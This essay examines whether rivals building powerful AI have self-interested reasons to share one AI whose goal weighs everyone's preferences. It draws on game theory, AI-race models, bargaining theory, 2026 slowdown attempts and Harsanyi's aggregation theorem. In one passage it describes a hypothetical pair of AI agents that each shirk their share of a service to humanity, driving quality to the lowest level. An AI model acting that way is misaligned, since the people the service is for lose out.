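# Does the Incentive to Cooperate Justify Designing AI to Account for Everyone's Preferences?

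## The question and the game theory behind it

Anyone who builds an AI system to act on people's behalf has to decide whose preferences it will try to satisfy. The system could serve one party, such as the developer or a government, or it could try to serve many people and compromise where their wishes conflict. The choice hardly matters for a system that books flights, but it matters a great deal for one powerful enough to shape a country's future. Some writers on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them) argue that even a selfish developer should choose to serve many people. Others can help with a powerful AI, block it or fight over it, and everyone involved may do better by agreeing on an AI that serves them all than by fighting over one that serves only the winner.

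In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asked whose values the first superhuman AI systems would serve. He considered two nations, allies or adversaries, deciding whether to deploy an extremely powerful system together, and a couple who buy a domestic robot and then give it conflicting commands. In both cases, Critch argued, a shared system has to appeal to each of its owners. If the terms don't suit one of them, that owner can get a separate machine instead, and there will be no shared system.

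Other proposals consider far more than two owners. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very advanced AI do what existing humans would agree they wanted if they knew more and had thought longer. The post *Moral Alignment* discusses Ronen Bar's idea that AI should be a positive force for all sentient beings, including animals.

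### Three claims and two kinds of reason

People who argue that the benefits of cooperation justify giving AI a goal that includes everyone can easily confuse three claims. The weakest is that self-interest gives a developer a reason to count some other people's preferences. A stronger claim is that it gives a reason to count everyone's preferences, and the strongest is that it gives a reason to count them equally.

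Suppose a company needs chips from one supplier and a licence from one government. Either could stop the project, so the company has a reason to offer both of them a say in what the AI will do. That reason doesn't apply to a farmer on another continent who has never heard of the company. Perhaps the farmer and millions of others could together make trouble for the company too, but that would need a separate argument. Even a reason to count everyone wouldn't settle the weights, meaning how much each party's preferences count in what the AI tries to bring about. An AI could count everyone while putting 60 per cent of its weight on the government, 39 per cent on the company and 1 per cent on the rest of humanity.

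The word "reason" is also ambiguous. I might count your preferences because doing so benefits me, since you have something I want or could hurt me. Or I might count them because I care about you or think leaving you out would be unfair. Moral philosophers have built rival theories on this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* traces one tradition to Thomas Hobbes and another to Immanuel Kant. Contractarians, who follow Hobbes, hold that moral rules are the ones self-interested people would agree to for mutual advantage. Contractualists, who follow Kant, start from respect for persons and ask which rules one could justify to each of them.

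Self-interest and fairness often support the same act, so it is easy to miss that they can diverge when circumstances change. If the supplier loses its monopoly, the company's self-interested reason to give it a say weakens or disappears, but a reason of fairness does not depend on the supplier's market position.

A being can also affect an AI's decisions when its own preferences aren't part of the AI's goal. Suppose a town has an AI run its parks, with a goal made up of the adult residents' preferences. One resident has a dog that is terrified of fireworks, and she badly wants quiet evenings for the dog's sake. So the AI moves the fireworks out of town, or at least becomes more likely to, even though its goal doesn't include the dog's preferences. The owner has direct weight, meaning that her own preferences are part of the goal. The dog has only indirect weight, because it counts only if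 someone with direct weight cares about it.

The dog may do very well out of this arrangement, but its position is precarious in ways that the owner's is not. If she stops caring, the dog's weight falls to zero. If she is wrong about what it wants, the AI will act on her error. And if her say is limited, she can't use the same part of it for both the dog and the tennis courts she wants for herself. With direct weight, the dog's own aversion to fireworks would be part of the AI's goal, whatever the owner felt. A rival government or company negotiating over a powerful AI will want direct weight for these reasons, since it has no reason to trust that the developer cares about it.

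### Why two sensible parties can both lose

The self-interested version of the argument rests on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its basic quantity is utility, a number for how much a party prefers an outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who laid the foundations of the field in 1944, derived these numbers from preferences over gambles. For example, a person's worst outcome might be assigned a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 4. A third outcome then has a utility of 3 if the person is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble with a three-quarters chance of the best outcome and a one-quarter chance of the worst.

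The zero and unit of a utility scale can be chosen freely, as on a thermometer. So a 3 for one person and a 3 for another do not mean that they are equally pleased, and anyone who proposes to weigh people's utilities equally needs a further rule for putting them on one scale.

The best-known game in the field is the prisoner's dilemma. Police have arrested two bank robbers and put them in separate cells. The prosecutor tells each that whoever confesses while the other stays silent will go free, and the silent one will serve a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Silence here is the cooperative move towards one's accomplice, and confession is "defection". Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use these utilities, with the first prisoner's number first in each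 pair:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second prisoner cooperates, the first gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so the first prisoner doesn't need to guess what the second will do. The second prisoner is in the same position, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Promising beforehand to cooperate doesn't change this, because a promise with no penalty for breaking it leaves the payoffs in the table the same.

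Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences for an audience of psychologists.

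None of this requires the players to be selfish. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both value work against global warming at 2 units of utility per dollar. Each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 units per dollar and, we can assume, cares nothing for the other's streets. If both give to climate work, each fund gets 40,000 units, since it values both donations. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000. But if one cleans its streets while the other gives to climate work, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000. Each fund therefore does better by cleaning streets whatever the other does, and both end up with 30,000 instead of 40,000. This happens because their aims differ, and altruists' aims can differ as much as anyone's. "Self-interest" in this line of argument means getting what one prefers, which may include a good deal of concern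 for others.

The two prisoners miss out on what economists call a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Here, that change would be moving from 1, 1 to 3, 3. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no Pareto improvement on it exists. Mutual cooperation is Pareto optimal, but so are the two lopsided outcomes, because any move away from 4, 0 would leave the first prisoner worse off. Pareto optimality therefore rules out waste but does not require fairness. Critch applies the same notion to a jointly owned machine, whose policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would serve one owner better without serving the other worse.

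### Two ways out

One way to reach 3, 3 is for the same two parties to play repeatedly, so that each can make its future cooperation depend on the other's present behaviour. The simplest such strategy, "grim trigger", is to cooperate until the other party defects, then defect for ever. John Nash described it in comments on a draft of Flood's report.

Whether grim trigger sustains cooperation depends on how patient the players are. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much a player values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. It can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose the other player is using grim trigger. Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). Defecting brings 4 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when δ is at least 1/3. For other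 payoffs the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. The threshold rises with T, so players need more patience when the temptation to defect is greater.

That condition applies when both players use grim trigger. It shows that cooperation is possible without guaranteeing it. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, however patient they are, and a family of results called the folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players have a wide range of equilibria between those extremes.

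Laboratory evidence supports this. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 subjects and fitted estimates for a game that, after rescaling, is the one in the table above. When the chance of another round was about one in ten, an estimated 20 per cent or so of experienced players would open by cooperating. The estimate rose to only about 50 per cent at a chance of one half, which is well above the one-third threshold, and to 81 per cent at nearly nine in ten. More players don't cooperate partly because they can't be sure the other player is using grim trigger, and whoever cooperates with a defector gets 0. Against a partner equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect throughout, grim trigger is a better choice than defecting throughout in this game only when δ reaches one half.

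For repetition to support cooperation, the players must also be unsure which round is the last. If both know, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have none in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. Some games are also played only once, and Conitzer and Oesterheld give nuclear war as an example.

The other way out is a binding agreement. A contract could oblige both prisoners to stay silent, penalize any breach heavily enough to deter it, and take effect only if both sign. If both sign, each gets 3. If either refuses, they play the original game and each gets 1. Signing can't hurt and may help, so even players who would never cooperate on trust alone have a reason to cooperate.

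The hard part is penalizing those who break an agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) notes that the branch of game theory that studies binding agreements assumes an outside enforcer, which rival states lack. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a partial substitute modeled on arms control, though it doesn't always succeed. Each side gives up options in small steps and checks that the other has done the same before continuing.

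The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. For the prisoners it is 1, 1. Neither will sign a contract that gives them less than 1, so the one who would get 0 will reject the 4, 0 outcome even though it is Pareto optimal.

A contract could also have the two prisoners draw lots instead of always requiring mutual silence. Suppose that one time in three both stay silent, and two times in three the first confesses while the second stays silent. The first prisoner's expected payoff is then about 3.67 and the second's is exactly 1. If the odds shift very slightly in the second prisoner's favour, both prefer this contract to none. It is also Pareto optimal, as are its mirror image and every point on the line that runs from one to the other through 3, 3. Theorists have proposed several rules for picking one point on such a line, called bargaining solutions, and these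 can give different answers. The incentive to cooperate gives the parties reason to choose a point on the line, but it doesn't determine which one. That choice accounts for most of the difference between taking someone's preferences into account and giving them equal weight.

### Who is playing

Every term defined so far depends on who counts as a player. When the two robbers stay silent, the outcome is Pareto optimal for them. The bank and its depositors would rather both robbers had confessed, but the table includes only the robbers' payoffs. Conitzer and Oesterheld mention a commercial case. When firms let algorithms set their prices and the algorithms learn to cooperate, the result is collusion at the customers' expense.

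Conitzer and Oesterheld also describe two AI agents that jointly provide a service to humanity. The service is only as good as the weaker agent's contribution. Each agent cares almost entirely about the service's quality, but has a slight added incentive to be the one that contributes less. That slight incentive is enough to make the lowest available quality the only equilibrium. Humanity has the largest stake in the outcome, but as they write, "we are not a player in the game".

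A theorist setting up a game lists the players, then their options and utilities, and only then calculates. If the list contains a developer, a chip supplier and a government, the calculation will return agreements among those three. Everyone else will count as the dog did, only to the extent that one of the three cares about them. Adding the farmer to the list may change the answer completely, but the case for doing so has to come from outside the theory, from facts about who can help or hinder or from a moral view about who ought to have a say.

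## Why rivals might prefer one shared AI to a race

The self-interested argument for sharing starts from a list of players who can affect one another's plans. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. Several parties can each build a powerful AI, or block or disrupt someone else's.
2. If they race or fight, they will destroy much of the value they are competing for.
3. They could instead build one AI whose goal gives weight to each of them, and each could trust it to pursue that goal.
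4. At least one such AI would leave every party better off than the race would.
5. Each party therefore has a self-interested reason to give weight to the others' preferences.

The first three lines are premises, and the other two are supposed to follow from them.

Critch gave much the same motive for studying jointly owned machines. Developers who understand the dangers and how long they take to address should want to design a system together instead of hurrying to finish separate ones. Two nations that can't agree may start an arms race that leaves each with less time to make its own system safe. Owners can end up building separate machines because the terms are unattractive or because bargaining is too difficult, so Critch wanted to make bargaining easier.

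### Which deals A and B would accept

Suppose A and B are each trying to build a powerful AI, and control of it is worth 100 to either. The loser gets nothing, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. Racing carries a 30 per cent chance of disaster. If there is no disaster, A wins 80 per cent of the time and B wins 20 per cent. A therefore expects 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 56 from the race, and B expects 0.7 × 0.2 × 100 = 14.

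A and B could instead build one AI together, more carefully, with a 10 per cent chance of disaster. That leaves an expected 90 to divide, compared with 70 from the race. This example assumes, for simplicity, that half the control is worth half as much as all of it. A expects 56 from the race, so it gains from the deal if its share of the 90 is more than about 62 per cent. B expects 14 from the race, so it gains if its share is more than about 16 per cent. Both therefore prefer the shared AI whenever A's share is between about 62 and 84 per cent.

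| | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 56 | 14 |
| Shared AI, best deal for B that A would accept | 56 | 34 |
| Shared AI, equal split | 45 | 45 |
| Shared AI, best deal for A that B would accept | 76 | 14 |

The deal creates 20 units of new value, but A will refuse an equal split because it would get 45 units, 11 fewer than the 56 it expects from racing.

Now add a third party, C, which can neither win the race nor disrupt anyone else's project. A and B can get the whole 90 without C, and anything they gave C would come out of their own shares, so they have no reason to offer it anything. C may still benefit from their deal, because the chance of a disaster has fallen from 30 to 10 per cent and a disaster would probably hurt C too. But C's preferences have no direct weight in the AI's goal, and they have indirect weight only if A or B cares about C. In the argument's conclusion,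 "each party" means the parties in the first premise, who can build, block or disrupt.

The range of acceptable deals depends heavily on the assumptions. If the race carried a disaster risk of more than about 44 per cent, A would expect less than 45 from it and would accept an equal split. A would also accept an equal split if victory were less decisive. If the winner got only 60 and the loser kept 40, A would expect about 39 from racing and B about 31, so an equal split would be better for both.

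Disaster might also be worse than losing the race. If it is worth −100 to each party instead of 0, A expects 26 from the race and 35 from an equal split of the shared AI, so A would agree to share equally. But B expects −16 from the race and −10 from standing aside while A builds the AI carefully and keeps all of it, so B would accept an agreement that gave it no share. A more dangerous race therefore strengthens the case for some agreement without giving B a stronger claim to half.

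### Who can build or block a powerful AI

The first premise plausibly holds for a small number of developers and governments. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). With gaps that small, a developer can't count on finishing before others can respond.

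However, a rival can be close behind without being a threat if it keeps up by copying the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American developers closely. Followers can train on the leaders' outputs, copy proven methods and read about promising techniques. If the leaders slow down, the followers have less to copy. The article concludes that the United States might not need an agreement with China to slow its own companies. If so, the American government has less reason to offer China anything.

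Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States probably needs an agreement with China. The two analyses differ more over how much time safety requires than over China's strength.

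### How much a race destroys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of the second premise. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

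A team gets a utility of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds instead, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the team gets s when it wins and s(1 − e) when an equally careful rival does. The cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/n, since it would have won one time in n anyway and will now win less safely. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), and the teams take full precautions if μ/(en) is 1 or more. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with both the number of teams and their enmity. It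 falls as μ rises, because cutting safety helps less when skill matters more.

The paper also solves the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, its formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, e = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
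| **Two teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, e = 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make every column worse here. The exception is when skill matters much more and teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Information makes the race less safe because teams use it to decide when to take risks. If everyone knows that the leader is only slightly ahead, the second team can overtake it by cutting safety a little, so the leader has to cut its own safety first. Teams that know nothing are safest in all four rows.

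In the model, enmity bears most directly on whose preferences an AI should serve. A team loses less from a rival's victory if the rival's AI will give weight to the team's preferences, so a believable promise to do so lowers the team's enmity. For two teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving enmity removes the danger entirely. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging projects, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. Their model also suggests that rivals with separate projects could gain if each promised that its AI would give weight to the other's preferences if it won.

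In this model, the teams choose once and never respond to one another. Later work drops this assumption and reaches some different conclusions. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-seeking firms choose at every moment how fast to advance their capabilities, while safety research advances at its own steady speed. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

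When that risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but "pacing" is, where firms that are level with each other advance together no faster than safety improves. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, so the same two firms might race or pace depending on what each expects the other to do.

A formula in the paper shows roughly how much risk makes pacing worthwhile. Suppose profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms raced, and safety advances half as fast as racing firms do. Pacing then gives up half of that growth, but it is still better for both firms than racing if the risk of disaster from racing is equivalent to a steady rate of at least 5 per cent a year. They may still race, because racing can remain an equilibrium even when both would prefer to pace.

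Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different result about information. They find that cheating on a slowdown is more attractive when a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Knowing a rival's strength tempts teams to cut corners when they choose only once, but it helps firms keep to a slowdown when they can watch each other and react. AI companies seem closer to the second situation, since they release models every few months.

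Governments may have more to lose than firms. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states that can each race towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause to make it safe. A state in the model can treat victory as all-important and still regard catastrophe as worse than defeat. If both states fear catastrophe enough, each will pause whatever the other does. With less fear, each may pause only if it trusts the other to do so, or the leader may pause while the laggard sees a chance to overtake. With less still, both race, especially when they are nearly level. The paper finds only limited room for a pause at present, but argues that fear of losing control is growing. Two of its seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, though the mathematics doesn't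 depend on those ties.

A race creates dangers besides skipped safety tests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would take time and money from safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety. Officials who can't bear to fall behind might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add the risk of nuclear instability. They also doubt that the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can, would gain a decisive advantage, and they conclude that racing is in nobody's self-interest.

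That conclusion is too strong unless it specifies the alternative to racing. A does better by racing than by accepting an equal share, so whether racing is in A's interest depends on the deal that B offers. A and B may also be able to reduce the danger by slowing down separately, with each still building its own AI for its own purposes. If this cut the risk to 10 per cent, A would expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72 and B would expect 18. Together they would get the same 90 as from a shared AI, and neither would have to give the other's preferences any weight. To show that rivals should share an AI, the argument must therefore establish that sharing is better than a careful race as well as a reckless one.

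Rivals might prefer one shared AI to a race if each expects more from a compromise than from trying to win. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, imagined two movements racing to control the first AGI. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each. But the ecologists may care most about species diversity and large animals, and the welfarists could remove much of the suffering elsewhere. A compromise might therefore be worth 60 to each side for certain. This gain comes from the two sides caring most about different things, so it would remain even if the race carried no risk of disaster, but it would disappear if they wanted exactly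 opposite things.

### Why rivals fight when a deal exists

If there is always a deal that both sides prefer to fighting, it is puzzling that anyone ever fights. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), examines this puzzle in the case of war. War is costly, so two states should do better by agreeing in advance to whatever result they expect from fighting and saving the cost. Fearon gives the example of two parties who can either divide $100 by agreement or pay $20 each to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

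More generally, let the whole prize be worth 1 to each side, let p be A's chance of winning, and let c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> be the harm that fighting itself does to A and B. Any deal that gives A a share between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub> is then better for both sides than fighting. This holds if there is some true probability of victory, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and they can divide the prize finely enough. Fearon considers three reasons why the two sides might still fail to reach such a deal.

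One is private information. If each side in the $100 example is certain that it would win, each values fighting at $80 and they can't agree. The same could happen to A and B. Suppose A still thinks it would win 80 per cent of the time, but B thinks its own chance is 60 per cent. A will insist on at least 56 and B on at least 42. That adds up to 98, and they have only 90 to divide.

The two sides fail to reach a deal because neither knows how strong the other is, and neither can trust what the other says about it. Each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms. An AI developer could prove its strength by revealing its methods, but its rival could then use them.

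An inability to commit can also prevent a deal, even when both sides know everything. Fearon uses this problem to explain preventive war. A declining state may attack a rising one because the rising state can't commit to not exploiting its future strength. A shared AI could shift power in the same way. The owner who controls the computers might later retrain the system to serve only that owner's goals, and by then the other owner might be too weak to object.

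The best deal for B that A would accept gives B an expected 34. If B thinks there is less than about a 41 per cent chance that A will keep its word, and expects nothing if A breaks it, that deal is worth less to B than the 14 it expects from racing. The race will then go ahead, even though a shared AI would be better for both. The third premise therefore holds only if the owners can agree on the AI's goal, inspect it, and prevent anyone from secretly changing it.

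Fearon finds his third explanation, indivisible stakes, the least convincing. Two princes can't both be king of Spain, but their backers could in principle pay each other, trade concessions on other issues, alternate or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Control of a single AI can also be shared, because one AI can serve a goal that mixes several parties' preferences. Critch also allows a machine to choose at random, once and for all, between policies that favour different owners.

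Some people refuse such bargains anyway. Fearon notes that alternating kings would have offended too many customs to be workable. Tomasik points out that offering people money for something they hold sacred can make them less willing to compromise, though they may still accept a concession on something else they hold sacred in return.

### Attempts to slow down in 2026

Events in 2026 gave some evidence about how well AI developers can commit themselves, though the agreements under discussion were only to slow down, a more modest aim than sharing control of an AI. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, which did not yet exist.

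On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called the delay very substantial in such a close race. But Lifland said that in the AI Futures Project's model it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, an estimate he thought slightly low. Anthropic had delayed one training run and continued the rest of its research.

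Amodei also announced that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland estimated that doing this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

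These estimates make the delay hard to read as a sign of good faith. If it hardly slowed Anthropic, the company gave up little, and rivals learn little about whether it would hold back when it had more to lose. They can't easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. It accepts that something moved, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Outside inspectors could provide better evidence, but a company would have to let them in.

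Companies that want a binding agreement also risk antitrust lawsuits. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four paying AI subscribers sued the companies six days later. They alleged that competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly are breaking antitrust law, which forbids rivals to collude at their customers' expense.

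The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, this rules out the remedy and leaves only slowing down alone, which no self-interested player will do. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety discussions, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that companies needn't wait for one. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out.

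The subscribers' worry is reasonable because a slowdown that protects the public from disaster could also protect four companies from competition. They are like C in the earlier example, since they can't build a frontier model and the companies didn't need their consent. But they can disrupt the agreement by suing, which gives the companies a reason to consider what they want. China can disrupt it more directly by continuing to build. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the Chinese state newspaper *China Daily* complaining that the American companies were proposing a club and had written the membership rules before announcing the guest list.

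## What an AI built for several owners must maximise

Suppose A and B agree to share an AI. Many choices will help one at the other's expense, so they have to give the AI a goal that specifies how to trade off their interests. The standard proposal is to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. The AI multiplies A's utility by one fixed number and B's by another, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest expected total. If the weights are 2 for A and 1 for B, it will give up one unit of A's utility only if B gains more than two.

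### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for a weighted sum in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark (2008), in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, set out what it assumes:

1. Each member of a group ranks gambles in a way that fits von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so expected utility describes each member's preferences.
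2. The group's own ranking (here, the AI's) fits the same axioms.
3. If every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

The members must also agree on the odds, because the probabilities of every gamble in this set-up are given. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

To see why, take three outcomes. X gives the two owners utilities of 1 and 0, Y gives them 0 and 1, and Z gives them ½ each. Each owner is indifferent between Z and a coin toss between X and Y, because the toss is also worth ½ to them. By the third assumption, the AI must be indifferent too. By the second, its utility for the toss is the average of its utilities for X and Y, so its utility for Z must equal that average. The same reasoning works for any odds, so the AI's utility must change linearly with the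 owners' utilities, as a weighted sum does.

An AI that preferred Z to the toss because Z gives everyone something would break one of these assumptions. Economists have argued since the 1960s about what the theorem implies for equity, as the literature cited in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) shows.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which on these assumptions could even be zero or negative. They must be positive if the AI also prefers one gamble to another whenever at least one owner does and no owner prefers the reverse. They are unique, up to a common multiple, if for each owner there is some pair of gambles where that owner has a preference and all the others are indifferent. Neither condition requires the weights to be equal.

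A player's weight also differs from the share of the payoff that player receives. In the robbers' game, a contract could give the two players 4 and 0, 3 and 3 if both stay silent, or 0 and 4. An AI enforcing the contract with equal weights would choose mutual silence, for a total of 6. With weights of 2 and 1, it would still choose silence, because the weighted total is 9, compared with 8 for the 4 and 0 outcome. It would switch to 4 and 0 only if the first robber's weight were more than three times the second's.

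A and B, on the other hand, have 90 units to divide, and whatever one gains the other loses. With equal weights, every division totals 90 and the AI has no reason to prefer any of them. If A's weight is even slightly greater, A gets everything. A contract that promises A 65 per cent must therefore state the division as well as the weights. Critch noticed this problem and suggested adjusting the owners' utilities slightly, so that the best available trade-offs form a curve and each pair of weights determines one point on it.

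### Equal weights need a common scale

The units of A's and B's utility scales are arbitrary, so giving each a weight of 1 does not establish that the AI treats them equally. If we halve all of B's numbers, we must double B's weight to keep the AI's behaviour the same. Weights of 1 and 1 on the old scale therefore describe the same AI as weights of 1 and 2 on the new one. The economist Amartya Sen raised this point against Harsanyi's theorem.

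Harsanyi accepted that utilities can't be added until they are in the same units. Harsanyi (2008) explained in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that a sum requires us to compare differences, such as whether A's gain is larger than B's loss. It doesn't require us to compare levels, meaning who is better off overall, although a rule that favours the worst-off person does.

In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins influentially denied that such comparisons mean anything, and many economists and philosophers have agreed, because we have direct access only to our own minds. Harsanyi replied that we make these comparisons all the time, for example when we give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. In his view, people's utilities differ because of their genes, education and experience, and the same psychological laws connect these causes to utility in everyone. We understand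 those laws poorly and will make mistakes, especially about people from very different cultures, but a mistaken comparison can still be meaningful. He allowed that some cases might be hopeless. For example, if a group claims to love a very esoteric kind of abstract art, an outsider may have no way to tell whether its members greatly enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

Rival governments are a harder case than friends, because each would gain more weight in the AI's objective by exaggerating how much it cares. Its choices between gambles wouldn't reveal the exaggeration, since they don't depend on the scale of its utilities. The owners could instead use a fixed rule to set a common scale, such as scoring each owner's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. But this rule gives an owner who risks only mild disappointment the same range as one who risks ruin.

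Even with a common scale, equal weights require another assumption. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a version of the theorem in which equal weights follow from assuming that the group doesn't mind if two people's utilities are swapped. Harsanyi also argued for equal weights by imagining an impartial observer with an equal chance of being anyone. Both arguments depend on impartiality, but A and B can want a deal without being impartial.

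Sen also objected that the numbers describing a person's choices between gambles may not measure how well off that person is. If each person's well-being were the cube of their number, an AI that added up the numbers would be adding the cube roots of people's well-being. This matters to a utilitarian, who wants to maximise total well-being, but less to A and B, who want the AI to respect their preferences.

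### Owners who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi assumes that all members of a group use the same probabilities, but an AI's owners often won't. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) remark in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people have very different views about how to get them. Critch showed that when owners' beliefs differ, an AI that gives each owner a fixed weight can miss deals that all of them would prefer.

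Critch's machine alternates between observing and acting for a fixed number of steps. The owners choose in advance a policy that specifies what it does after every possible history. Each owner has a utility function and beliefs about how the world works and what the machine will observe. Their beliefs differ even though each knows what the other believes.

A policy is Pareto optimal for two such owners exactly when there are starting weights w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> such that, after every history h, the machine chooses the action a that maximises

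w<sub>1</sub> × P<sub>1</sub>(h) × E<sub>1</sub>[U<sub>1</sub> | h, a] + w<sub>2</sub> × P<sub>2</sub>(h) × E<sub>2</sub>[U<sub>2</sub> | h, a]

P<sub>1</sub>(h) is the probability that owner 1 initially assigned to the observations in h, given the machine's actions. E<sub>1</sub>[U<sub>1</sub> | h, a] is the utility that owner 1 would expect after h if the machine took action a and then followed the rest of the policy. The terms for owner 2 are defined the same way. Each expectation depends on what the machine will do later, so the calculation is recursive, starting at the last step and working backwards.

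The machine evaluates each owner's prospects using that owner's beliefs, and multiplies each owner's starting weight by the probability that owner assigned to the observations. The product w<sub>1</sub> × P<sub>1</sub>(h) acts as owner 1's current weight, which grows relative to owner 2's whenever owner 1 predicts an observation better.

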